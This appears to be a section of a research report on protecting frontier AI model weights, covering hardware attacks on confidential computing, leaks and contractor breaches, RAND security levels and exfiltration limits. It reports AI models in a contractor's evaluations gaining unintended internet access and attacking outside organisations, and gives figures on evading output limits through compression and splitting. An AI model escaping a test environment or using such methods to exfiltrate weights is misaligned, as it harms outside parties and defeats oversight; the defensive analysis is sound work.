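Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

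One reason is that the makers designed these features for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. Another is that Intel gave up stronger encryption so that it could protect more memory. Its earlier version for personal computers used encryption that changed with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte, and a large model needs the extra memory.

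Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors through a software update, so repairing this would require new hardware. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for it unrealistic.

The exclusion makes sense for a customer who trusts its cloud company and worries about hackers. It makes much less sense for a developer who suspects the cloud company, because that company controls the building, employs the technicians and decides when someone opens a server. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia designed its confidential mode on the assumption that an attacker may have physical access to the server and its main memory. But the mode depends on Intel and AMD processors, and neither company promises that its processors will withstand such an attacker.

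### Attacks through software alone

The chip makers do accept responsibility for attacks that a provider could carry out with software. In April 2026 Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich published *FABRICKED*, which describes an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines. They showed that altered start-up firmware could interfere with the processor's internal connections, so that the protection never started properly but the processor reported that it had. The server's operator could then read and change a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports.

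The Fabricked attack worked every time and needed no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The start-up firmware is normally controlled by the provider and is untrusted in AMD's threat model. AMD therefore accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates for three generations of processors.

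Like Fabricked, *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a software attack on AMD's protected virtual machines. The attack uses a part of the processor that earlier researchers had largely ignored.

A developer can respond to these flaws by setting its key service to refuse any machine without the latest firmware, but this works only once a fix exists. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, eight months before publication. A provider that had found the flaw on its own before the fix could have used it without the developer noticing.

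### Checking who has the machine

Since the known physical attacks have no general fix, several groups want attestation to also identify who runs the machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the key service compares the certificate with the server's attestation. In tests on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

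This would stop an important version of the TEE.fail attack. A thief who extracted an attestation key from a server at home could not pass that server off as one of the cloud company's, because the maker's certificate links the key to a particular processor. The cloud company would also have to withdraw the certificate when it sold or retired a server, or the next owner could still pass the check.

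Intel has a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key with a similar effect. Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor is more widely useful because any organisation can adopt it and it works with several makers' processors.

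These schemes can show a developer which provider owns a machine, but none of them protects the developer from that provider. TEE Anchor assumes that nobody can physically attack the provider's machines, and that assumption fails if the provider is the attacker.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker can also defeat attestation by redirecting a network connection, so that a client checks a genuine machine but encrypts its data for a compromised one. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, they tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A key service with this weakness could check the intended server but send the key to a compromised one.

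Sakurai is more optimistic. He argues that if the connection is well designed, an attacker first needs a secret key from inside the protected area, and that getting one requires physical access. If he is right, proof of who runs the machine would help here too. But his argument assumes that the provider is honest and that the protected software doesn't leak its keys in some other way.

### Other customers on the same machine

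A provider may rent parts of one server to several customers. It can separate the customers with containers, which are software packages that share the server's operating system, or with virtual machines, which each have their own. Containers use fewer resources, but a program that escapes from one may reach everything on the server, including another customer's weights.

Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, has had several serious flaws. In September 2024 Nvidia patched one, CVE-2024-0132, that could let a malicious container reach the server's own files. In July 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a batch of vulnerabilities, including another critical flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that could let attackers run their own code and gain higher privileges. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists toolkit versions up to and including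 1.17.7 as affected.

Separate virtual machines reduce this danger, because a program that escapes its container is still inside its own customer's virtual machine. If the virtual machines are confidential, even an attacker who reaches the server's operating system can't simply read the memory of the other virtual machines. Nvidia supports several confidential virtual machines on one H100 server, each with its own GPU.

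Some leaks between customers are much smaller. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23290* (2025) records a flaw in Nvidia's GPU-sharing software that let one customer see performance figures that other customers' work could affect. No one was known to have exploited it when the entry appeared. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between separate GPUs that share a server's memory system. Such leaks may reveal what sort of work another customer is doing, but they are probably far too slow for copying terabytes of weights.

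Rowhammer may be more serious. An attacker reads the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. In April 2026 three research teams reported such attacks on Nvidia Ampere graphics cards. One team used changed bits on the GPU to gain access to all of the CPU's memory, and so to the whole machine, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*.

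Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory as a defence. Amir (2026) reports in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that GPUThor, a newer attack on workstation GPUs, casts doubt on that advice. The cards named in these reports are for gaming and workstations and use a different type of memory from the H100 and B200. The results are a warning to data centres that rent out such cards, but they don't show that the attack works on the accelerators that usually run frontier models.

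A developer can avoid most of these risks by renting whole servers. For a large model this adds little cost, since the model may fill all eight of a server's GPUs anyway.

### Which attackers it stops

How well confidential computing works depends mainly on whether the attacker can touch the server:

| Attacker | Result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Curious administrator with remote access | Usually stopped | Firmware is up to date, and the key service checks it |
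| Another customer | Usually stopped | Each customer has a separate virtual machine and GPU |
| Technician with an interposer | Not reliably stopped | The provider has to keep physical access and software control in different hands |
| The provider itself | Not stopped | It has physical access, software control and machines that pass an ownership check |

Confidential computing still makes theft harder for a dishonest provider. One administrator could copy the weights from an ordinary server remotely in minutes. To steal them from an up-to-date confidential server, the provider would probably have to send someone to install a device, and that person might leave evidence or tell others. The risk of exposure could deter a company with a reputation to lose, but perhaps not one acting under orders from its government.

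Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud were both offering H100s in confidential mode by 2025. The clearest known use for frontier weights is the version of Gemini that Google offers for customers' premises, which runs inside confidential virtual machines. Customers have physical access to those servers, so memory-bus attacks are a more direct concern than in Google's own data centres. Meta uses confidential computing in its Private Processing system for WhatsApp, but to protect users' messages rather than to hide weights from a provider. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic relies on confidential computing to protect the weights of its leading models on rented machines.

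## Reported incidents involving contractors and partners

Incident reports are evidence of what has gone wrong when developers let other organisations host, use or test a model, while laboratory attacks show what a dishonest host could do with a model in its custody.

### A delivery by hand

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed security and locked metal briefcases. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the briefcases contained the weights of OpenAI's o3 model. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet.

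In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado (OpenAI, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the model. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised to review proposed uses selectively and have researchers with security clearances provide advice. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network by late August.

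A machine that is cut off from the internet can't download a model, so somebody has to bring it. File size probably had little to do with the use of briefcases, since even a trillion-parameter model fits on one drive. Hand delivery also keeps most strangers out of the handover. There was no freight broker to deceive, and the people carrying the briefcases presumably knew who was supposed to receive them.

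Most of the risk comes after the journey, because the copy stays at the laboratory for as long as scientists use it. OpenAI owns the weights, but the laboratory has custody of them and decides who can log in. OpenAI probably can't monitor a classified machine from its own offices. Public accounts leave out whether OpenAI encrypted the drives, who had the key, and what happens to the copy when a newer model replaces o3.

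Nobody has reported a loss from Venado. The delivery became public because both organisations wanted to announce the partnership, and it is weak evidence of how developers usually send weights to their cloud providers.

### Two leaks of weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the four versions took up about 235 gigabytes, small enough to store on a laptop. Hobbyists were soon running and modifying the smaller versions at home.

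Meta asked websites to remove some of the copies, but other people already had the files. The company said some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended its decision to share the model with researchers. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

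The second leak came from a customer of the French developer Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight with fewer bits to save space.

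Mensch also said that the copy was watermarked, but not whether Mistral used the watermark to identify the source. It would also have helped that Mistral had only a few early customers to consider, whereas Meta had given LLaMA to so many people that any of them could have been the leaker. Finding the source did not reverse the leak. Mistral did not name the customer, and Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider crediting the company.

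In Mistral's case, and probably in Meta's, the leaker had received the weights legitimately. Encrypting the transfer would have made no difference, because the recipient needed a readable copy to run the model. Once the recipient had that copy, the developer relied mainly on the recipient's promise not to share it.

Both developers could respond mildly because Meta had meant LLaMA for wide use in research and Mistral's model was already out of date. A developer that lost its best unreleased model in the same way would have far more at stake and no better way to recover it.

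### Mercor and the compromised software component

The 2026 incidents involved data and access, with no reported loss of model weights. Mercor is one of a few firms that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers rely on to produce training data, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Such firms can learn details of training methods that their customers hide from one another.

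Attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program use many AI models. They used a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen login details to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

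A company can reduce this risk by waiting a few days before it installs a new version of a component. Someone will often find the malicious code in that time, and in this case an hour would have been enough. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

How much the attackers took from Mercor is uncertain. The Next Web (2026) gives a total of about four terabytes and, citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, breaks it down as follows:

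- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a 211-gigabyte database of users
- about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents

The files may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. The hackers claimed to have four terabytes of data, but TechRepublic notes that Mercor had not confirmed this, and hackers have reasons to exaggerate.

The total is also a poor measure of the damage to AI developers. If the claims are right, most of the data is recordings and documents of people who worked or applied to work for Mercor. A few pages of instructions to data labellers could be more useful to a competitor than all the video, since they might reveal which skills a developer was trying to teach its next model.

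It isn't clear who was responsible for the attack. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, the evidence points to a group called TeamPCP, although someone claimed the breach in the name of another group, Lapsus$. Both may have taken part. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM and Lapsus$ then used that compromise to get into Mercor.

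Mercor has borne most of the consequences. Meta paused all its work with the firm indefinitely, and people whose information was in the files have filed class actions. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The maintainers of LiteLLM had no contract with Meta or OpenAI, so neither developer could easily have set security requirements for them. A developer can require a contractor to check the software it uses, but may not know which components that includes.

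### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to about 40 companies because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A few members of a private online forum got in on the same day, according to a Bloomberg report of 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, summarises how they reportedly did it:

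1. One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic and already had some access through that job.
2. The group knew something about how Anthropic had named and located earlier models. This information reportedly came from the Mercor breach.
3. They used it to guess where Mythos was and opened the model there.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Members had used Mythos regularly since the first day, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware reports that they asked it for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. The group also tried other unreleased Anthropic models, according to SC Media.

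Anthropic has confirmed much less than this, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the company had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its outside vendors or affected its own systems. Anthropic does not appear to have named the vendor or publicly confirmed any connection with Mercor.

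Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied the Mythos weights, although some headlines said that the group had "leaked" the model. The group was using the model on a machine that someone else controlled, so Anthropic or its vendor could still close the account and check the logs.

Even after the group guessed the model's location, the system should have checked whether the account had permission to use Mythos. Either that check was missing, the contractor's permissions were too broad, or the group also had somebody else's login. Less predictable location names would help a little, but a contractor may learn them at work.

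The link to Mercor may matter less than it seems. Tom's Hardware reports that the breach at LiteLLM led to one at Mercor, which led to one at Anthropic. Mercor confirmed that it was a victim of the LiteLLM attack, but the evidence connecting Mercor to Mythos is weaker because it depends on Bloomberg's reporting. Even if Bloomberg is right, the stolen information only hinted at where to look, and the contractor's access contributed more to the breach.

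David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an incident like this "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. That point is sound, but his conclusion that China must have got in already is a guess. The forum group apparently needed someone with a job at a contractor. A foreign intelligence service would need to recruit such a person or steal a login, which a capable state could do, but this case isn't evidence that one did.

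Contractors' software can expose a developer's internal discussions too. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had entered Anthropic's staff messaging service, Slack, through flaws in third-party products. An attacker with the same access might have found details of unreleased models or of how the company protects them.

### One testing firm, several developers

Irregular, a security firm, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta before release. For some tests, developers give it access to models with certain safeguards switched off so it can measure what the models can do. In 2026, all three developers disclosed that models in Irregular's test environment had unintended internet access, which affected organisations outside the tests. None of the developers reported losing model weights.

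The order in which the companies found out is as important as the fault itself:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest incidents that Anthropic later identified took place |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its records, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the outside organisations |
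| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
| 4–5 August | OpenAI and Meta made their own disclosures |
| Mid-August | Irregular published its findings |

The incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which models escaped one of OpenAI's test environments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six. The two outside organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

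Anthropic could search only its own runs. Irregular was the only company positioned to know that the same fault might affect others, and it told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. The shared contractor spread one mistake across three competitors, but it was also able to warn them. With three separate testers, a mistake at one would have affected fewer developers, but a developer that found it would have had less reason to consider whether its rivals were affected.

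This arrangement depends on the contractor's willingness to tell everyone. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular whether any other clients had the same problem, and the firm declined to answer while its investigation continued. It may owe its clients confidentiality, but it also has a commercial reason to say as little as possible, and outsiders can't tell which was decisive.

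### Who was responsible for the open connection

The companies describe the cause differently. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, by Pardesi and Dey, reports that Meta cited a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI (2026) also cited a misconfiguration of the test environment. Anthropic cited both a misconfiguration and "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner." EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the firm had fixed this the same day.

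If the cause was a misconfiguration, where both companies had agreed to keep the models offline and an engineer at Irregular left a connection open, the error was mainly Irregular's. If it was a misunderstanding, where the companies had never settled whether the models should be offline, both were at fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* somewhat supports the second explanation. The firm writes that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with customers.

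Before the first run, somebody could have tested whether the machine was closed off by trying to reach an outside website from it. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring and a closer reading of the logs. It says that both sides missed opportunities, and that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for a developer, because each party can easily leave a shared duty to the other, and only the developer can refuse to supply the model until it has seen proof that the environment is closed.

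Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because its tests ask models to behave like attackers, so ordinary security tools raise alarms about expected activity, and because the unwanted cases were fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. This explains why staff might miss a strange log entry, but anyone could have checked the untested internet connection without reading logs. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called such precautions "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Semafor reports that by early August, Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new containment process.

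The UK's AI Security Institute, another outside tester, detected a problem much faster. It had deliberately given models internet access but had not intended everything they did with it. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular's staff believed the environment was closed and may not have been watching for outgoing traffic. But it suggests that a tester can notice such activity without waiting for a customer to search old records.

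Irregular's published account drew criticism for what it left out. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the account doesn't give the total number of incidents. Irregular argued that the disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that incidents with the same cause can still be separate. He also objected that the account gives no dates and names nobody responsible for the fixes, so outsiders can't verify them.

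Woodward's objection about counting matters in practice because a developer deciding whether to keep using a shared tester needs to know how many failures there were, when each began and who was harmed. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems or data, but that statement covers only the developers. The outside organisations were not customers of anyone involved and had no contract under which to demand an explanation. Irregular says it ensured they were told, but gives no dates. Neither Irregular nor the developers have said whether they informed regulators, who may have had a right to be told.

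According to SC Media's October 2026 commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a developer can specify the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping a test, but if the tester discovers a fault in its equipment three months later, the contract may not oblige it to work out which customers' tests were affected. The commentary recommends that every test leave a record of the software version, the configuration and the person who approved it. With such records, Irregular could probably have identified the affected runs quickly and given a number when asked about other clients.

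Anthropic has since signed an agreement with another outside organisation, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic permits its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The investigation is much better evidence than a company's account of itself, but it covers only one of Irregular's customers.

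Trajectory Labs, another testing firm, had a problem similar to Irregular's. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 that involved the firm. No one gained access to private data. The case is unusual among those covered here because the target, Epoch AI, published the report.

### What is known to have been lost

| What was lost | Case | How the public learned of it | Who answered for it |
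|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | LLaMA, 2023 | A public download link | Meta; nobody identified the leaker |
| Weights | Mistral's model, 2024 | An anonymous upload | Mistral, which blamed a customer's employee |
| Access | Mythos, 2026 | A press report based on evidence from the group | Anthropic, which opened an investigation; the vendor is unnamed |
| Credentials | LiteLLM, 2026 | Discovery of the malicious versions | Largely the companies that had installed them |
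| Data | Mercor, 2026 | Mercor's confirmation and the hackers' claims | Mercor, through lawsuits and suspended work |
| Control of a test environment | Irregular, 2026 | Disclosures by its customers | Irregular and the developers, in disputed shares |

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The Mistral leak comes closest, since the company had not released that model, but the model was old and the person who leaked it worked for a legitimate customer. Accusations that one company copied another's model by training on its answers don't count, because the imitator never has the original weights.

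How reassuring this is depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose that thieves had stolen frontier weights five times, and that each theft had a 10% chance of becoming known. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming known, the figure would be only 3%. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against a series of thefts by careless or boastful thieves, but it does little to rule out a few by disciplined ones. A state that wanted a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

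Both leaks of weights became known because someone posted the file for anyone to download, and the Mythos group showed a journalist what it could do. A developer that noticed a quieter theft might not announce it, because an announcement could alarm customers and reveal to the thief what investigators knew. Contractors also worry about losing several customers at once.

The number of known cases of each kind is also a misleading guide to risk. Far more contractors have accounts than have copies of weights, so access failures would be more common even if each account were safer than each copy. Nobody publishes how many accounts or copies exist, so failure rates can't be calculated.

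Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic's review of July 2026 found three incidents. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic could run that search because it had the transcripts, but a developer would receive none from a model running on stolen weights.

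## Threat analyses and the protection of a weight transfer

Few thefts of model weights are known, so security experts work out what an attacker could do and which defences would stop it. Much of this work builds on RAND's 2024 study, whose 32 interviewees included 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and six from the security industry.

RAND's researchers listed 38 routes to a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five classes of attacker and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed by each route in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. Scores rise in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of up to 20% to 5 for a chance of more than 80%. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps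 remain.

Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for a top-priority operation by a leading state. Getting a spy hired also scores 5 for such an operation but only 1 for a syndicate.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, which is the protection a developer would need to stop it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
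|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypted weights, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, a check on every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
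| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A fully isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |

The upper levels also need independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

### Suppliers, buildings and the five settings

A supplier can endanger a developer through the equipment it sells, the code it writes or the information it holds, even if its business has nothing to do with computing. RAND cites the theft of financial data on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target, in which the attackers entered the network through the heating and ventilation system. RAND recommends that, from level 3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material be as secure as the developer. It also says that no third-party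 service should have access to the weights.

That last rule is hard to follow when renting a training cluster, since the provider has custody of the drives. RAND does allow cloud storage at level 3, on machines that no other customer uses. But the developer or a high-end security firm has to guard the building, and RAND rules out leaving this to the building's owner. A provider like CoreWeave, which doesn't control the operation of its leased sites, might struggle to meet that condition. At level 4, the developer's hardware needs at least its own room, and RAND suspects that no standard cloud service would qualify.

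Encryption alone doesn't protect against an intruder with physical access, who can install a device that records passwords or keys the next time an authorised person uses the machine. A USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip costs about $180. Intruders can also use force. RAND cites a Chicago data centre where robbers overpowered a guard and took servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. They apparently wanted the hardware, but a thief looking for weights could use the same method.

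RAND considers five settings in which people use weights:

- training the model
- research on the trained model, such as training it further for a particular task
- use by the developer's own staff
- a public service over the internet
- use on another organisation's premises.

A public service is fairly easy to restrict, because the software only has to accept and return text. Researchers need more freedom, and many of their usual tools read the weights directly. RAND suggests giving them reviewed software that is hard to misuse for copying the weights, a machine with a strict limit on output, or a room with no outside connection.

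The fifth setting is the hardest to secure because another organisation has custody of the machine. At level 5, RAND would put the weights in a sealed device that can run the model but has no function for releasing them. RAND knew of no such product in 2024 and judged that level 5 as a whole was impossible at the time.

### What others have built on it

Some later work deals with parts of what level 5 would need. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes early limits on the data leaving the systems that store the company's model weights, which Anthropic called a step towards disconnecting the weights from outside networks entirely, if necessary.

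*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses a harder case, in which the attacker already controls the server that runs the model. The defender still benefits from the large size of the weights and from the predictability of the server's work, which gives the defender a chance of noticing answers that the model would not have produced. However, users expect to make an enormous number of requests, so the attacker has a lot of traffic in which to hide stolen data. The paper does not cover theft of the machine itself, so its method would not protect a developer from a provider's technician who steals the hardware.

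Anthropic's 2025 measures have a more important gap for handovers. They were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders includes anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, which would normally include the people who arrange a weight transfer.

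RAND has since extended its framework from weights to know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. These techniques are harder to contain than weights because they are also in documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in a conversation. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A weight transfer can undermine this defence because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

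In a 2026 paper published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, Hurel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to outside testers. They set types of access against types of risk in a matrix and rate most combinations low, medium or high. They rate the risk of model theft as medium for ordinary queries and high for reading the model's internals. Permission to change the internals is the most dangerous type of access overall, because a tester could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. The ratings help a developer ask the right questions before granting access, but Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and "high" doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

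### How far to trust the judgements

RAND's scores correspond to probabilities, but nobody has calibrated them against records of actual attacks. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack routes, and the published scores are a rough centre of their opinions. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about suppliers, physical access and the recruitment of insiders, the routes that matter most when contractors transfer hardware or weights.

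Experts disagreed even more about the upper security levels. Some thought that level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

The scores also don't measure how often anyone tries. If a state had an 80% chance of success per operation, a developer would still need to know whether to expect one operation a year or one every twenty years. The lack of confirmed thefts doesn't establish that rate. RAND argues that its assessments are more likely to understate the danger, because many state operations never become public. This secrecy is a good reason for caution, but it also makes the scores hard to disprove.

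The incidents of 2026 partly test RAND's analysis, whose list already included malicious code in outside software (LiteLLM), vendors with access to information (Mercor) and wrongly configured systems (Irregular). This suggests the list is a good guide to what can go wrong, although 38 categories this broad would cover most incidents anyway. Developers could test the scores better by asking experts to predict the results of simulated break-ins and publishing how often the attackers succeeded. Until someone does, the scores are more useful for deciding which defences to build first than for estimating losses.

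### A transfer, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to send a one-terabyte model to a provider's new data centre. The following procedure combines measures from RAND and Anthropic with ordinary cryptographic practice:

1. **Approval.** An engineer requests the copy, gives a reason and logs in with a physical security key. A second person has to approve, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic uses this arrangement for access to its weights. For a full copy, RAND also wants a senior executive to agree, and would let no more than 20 people make copies at all.
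2. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the file with a 256-bit key before it leaves, and calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the encrypted file.
3. **Verification.** The provider calculates the hash of the file it received, and the developer compares the two. If they differ, somebody has changed the file or it was damaged on the way, and the provider discards it.
4. **Checking the destination.** The developer confirms that the receiving machines are the intended ones and are running approved software.
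5. **Sending the key.** The key goes separately from the file, directly to the machines that passed the check. A key service can do this automatically on the strength of their attestation.
6. **Logging.** The developer records the new copy, including the model version, the machines, the people who approved it, the key and the planned deletion date.
7. **Closing the route.** The developer shuts the connection used for the transfer and restores the usual limit on outgoing data.

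The order matters because the encrypted file is useless without the key. If something goes wrong in the first four steps, the developer can stop, and whoever has the file has only a terabyte of unreadable data. After the fifth step, the security of the weights depends on the provider. The same reasoning applies to a drive that a courier carries by hand, as in the delivery to Los Alamos, so the key should not travel in the same briefcase.

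Two-person approval fails if the second person approves everything, or if an attacker controls both accounts. RAND recommends, at level 4, a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the software that guards the weights take effect, so that others have time to object. A similar delay before a full copy would cause little disruption, since new data centres are planned more than a day ahead.

Checking the machines isn't enough if the organisation running them is careless. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access. A developer would need to examine evidence of these controls well before the transfer, because it can't inspect a partner's staff procedures in the few minutes before sending a key.

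The key needs especially careful protection because it is only 32 bytes long. Many experts believe that side-channel attacks, which pick up traces such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, are too slow to steal the weights, but these attacks can be fast enough to steal a key. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop such a theft, because 32 bytes would fit within the limit.

The log matters most months later, when people have forgotten why a copy exists. RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route. They may be backups, intermediate versions left over from training, or a file that a researcher meant to keep for a day. In one of its non-AI examples, a thief stole a US government employee's laptop containing the personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. A log lists only the copies made through the approved route, so the developer also has to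 search its network for others. It usually can't search the provider's backups, so it has to ask the provider about copies there.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data uses the size of the weights against the thief. At 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte is gone in about 13 minutes, probably before anyone has read the first alarm. At one megabit per second it takes

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days.

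The limit is useful even if it only delays the theft, because the delay gives the developer time to notice. If monitoring has a 5% chance each day of detecting the theft, the thief's chance of staying undetected for 93 days is 0.95⁹³, or just under 1%.

Compressing or splitting the file weakens this protection. Weights can lose much of their precision and still work, and RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief needs only four bits per parameter. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, got a small open model down to little more than one bit per parameter without much loss of ability, and think that larger models may compress even further. For a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up one terabyte at eight bits each, the figures are:

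| What the thief sends | Size | Time | Chance of staying undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bits per parameter | 1 TB | 93 days | 1% |
| Four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 46 days | 9% |
| One bit per parameter | 125 GB | 12 days | 55% |
| Eight bits per parameter, split over ten connections | 1 TB | 9 days | 62% |

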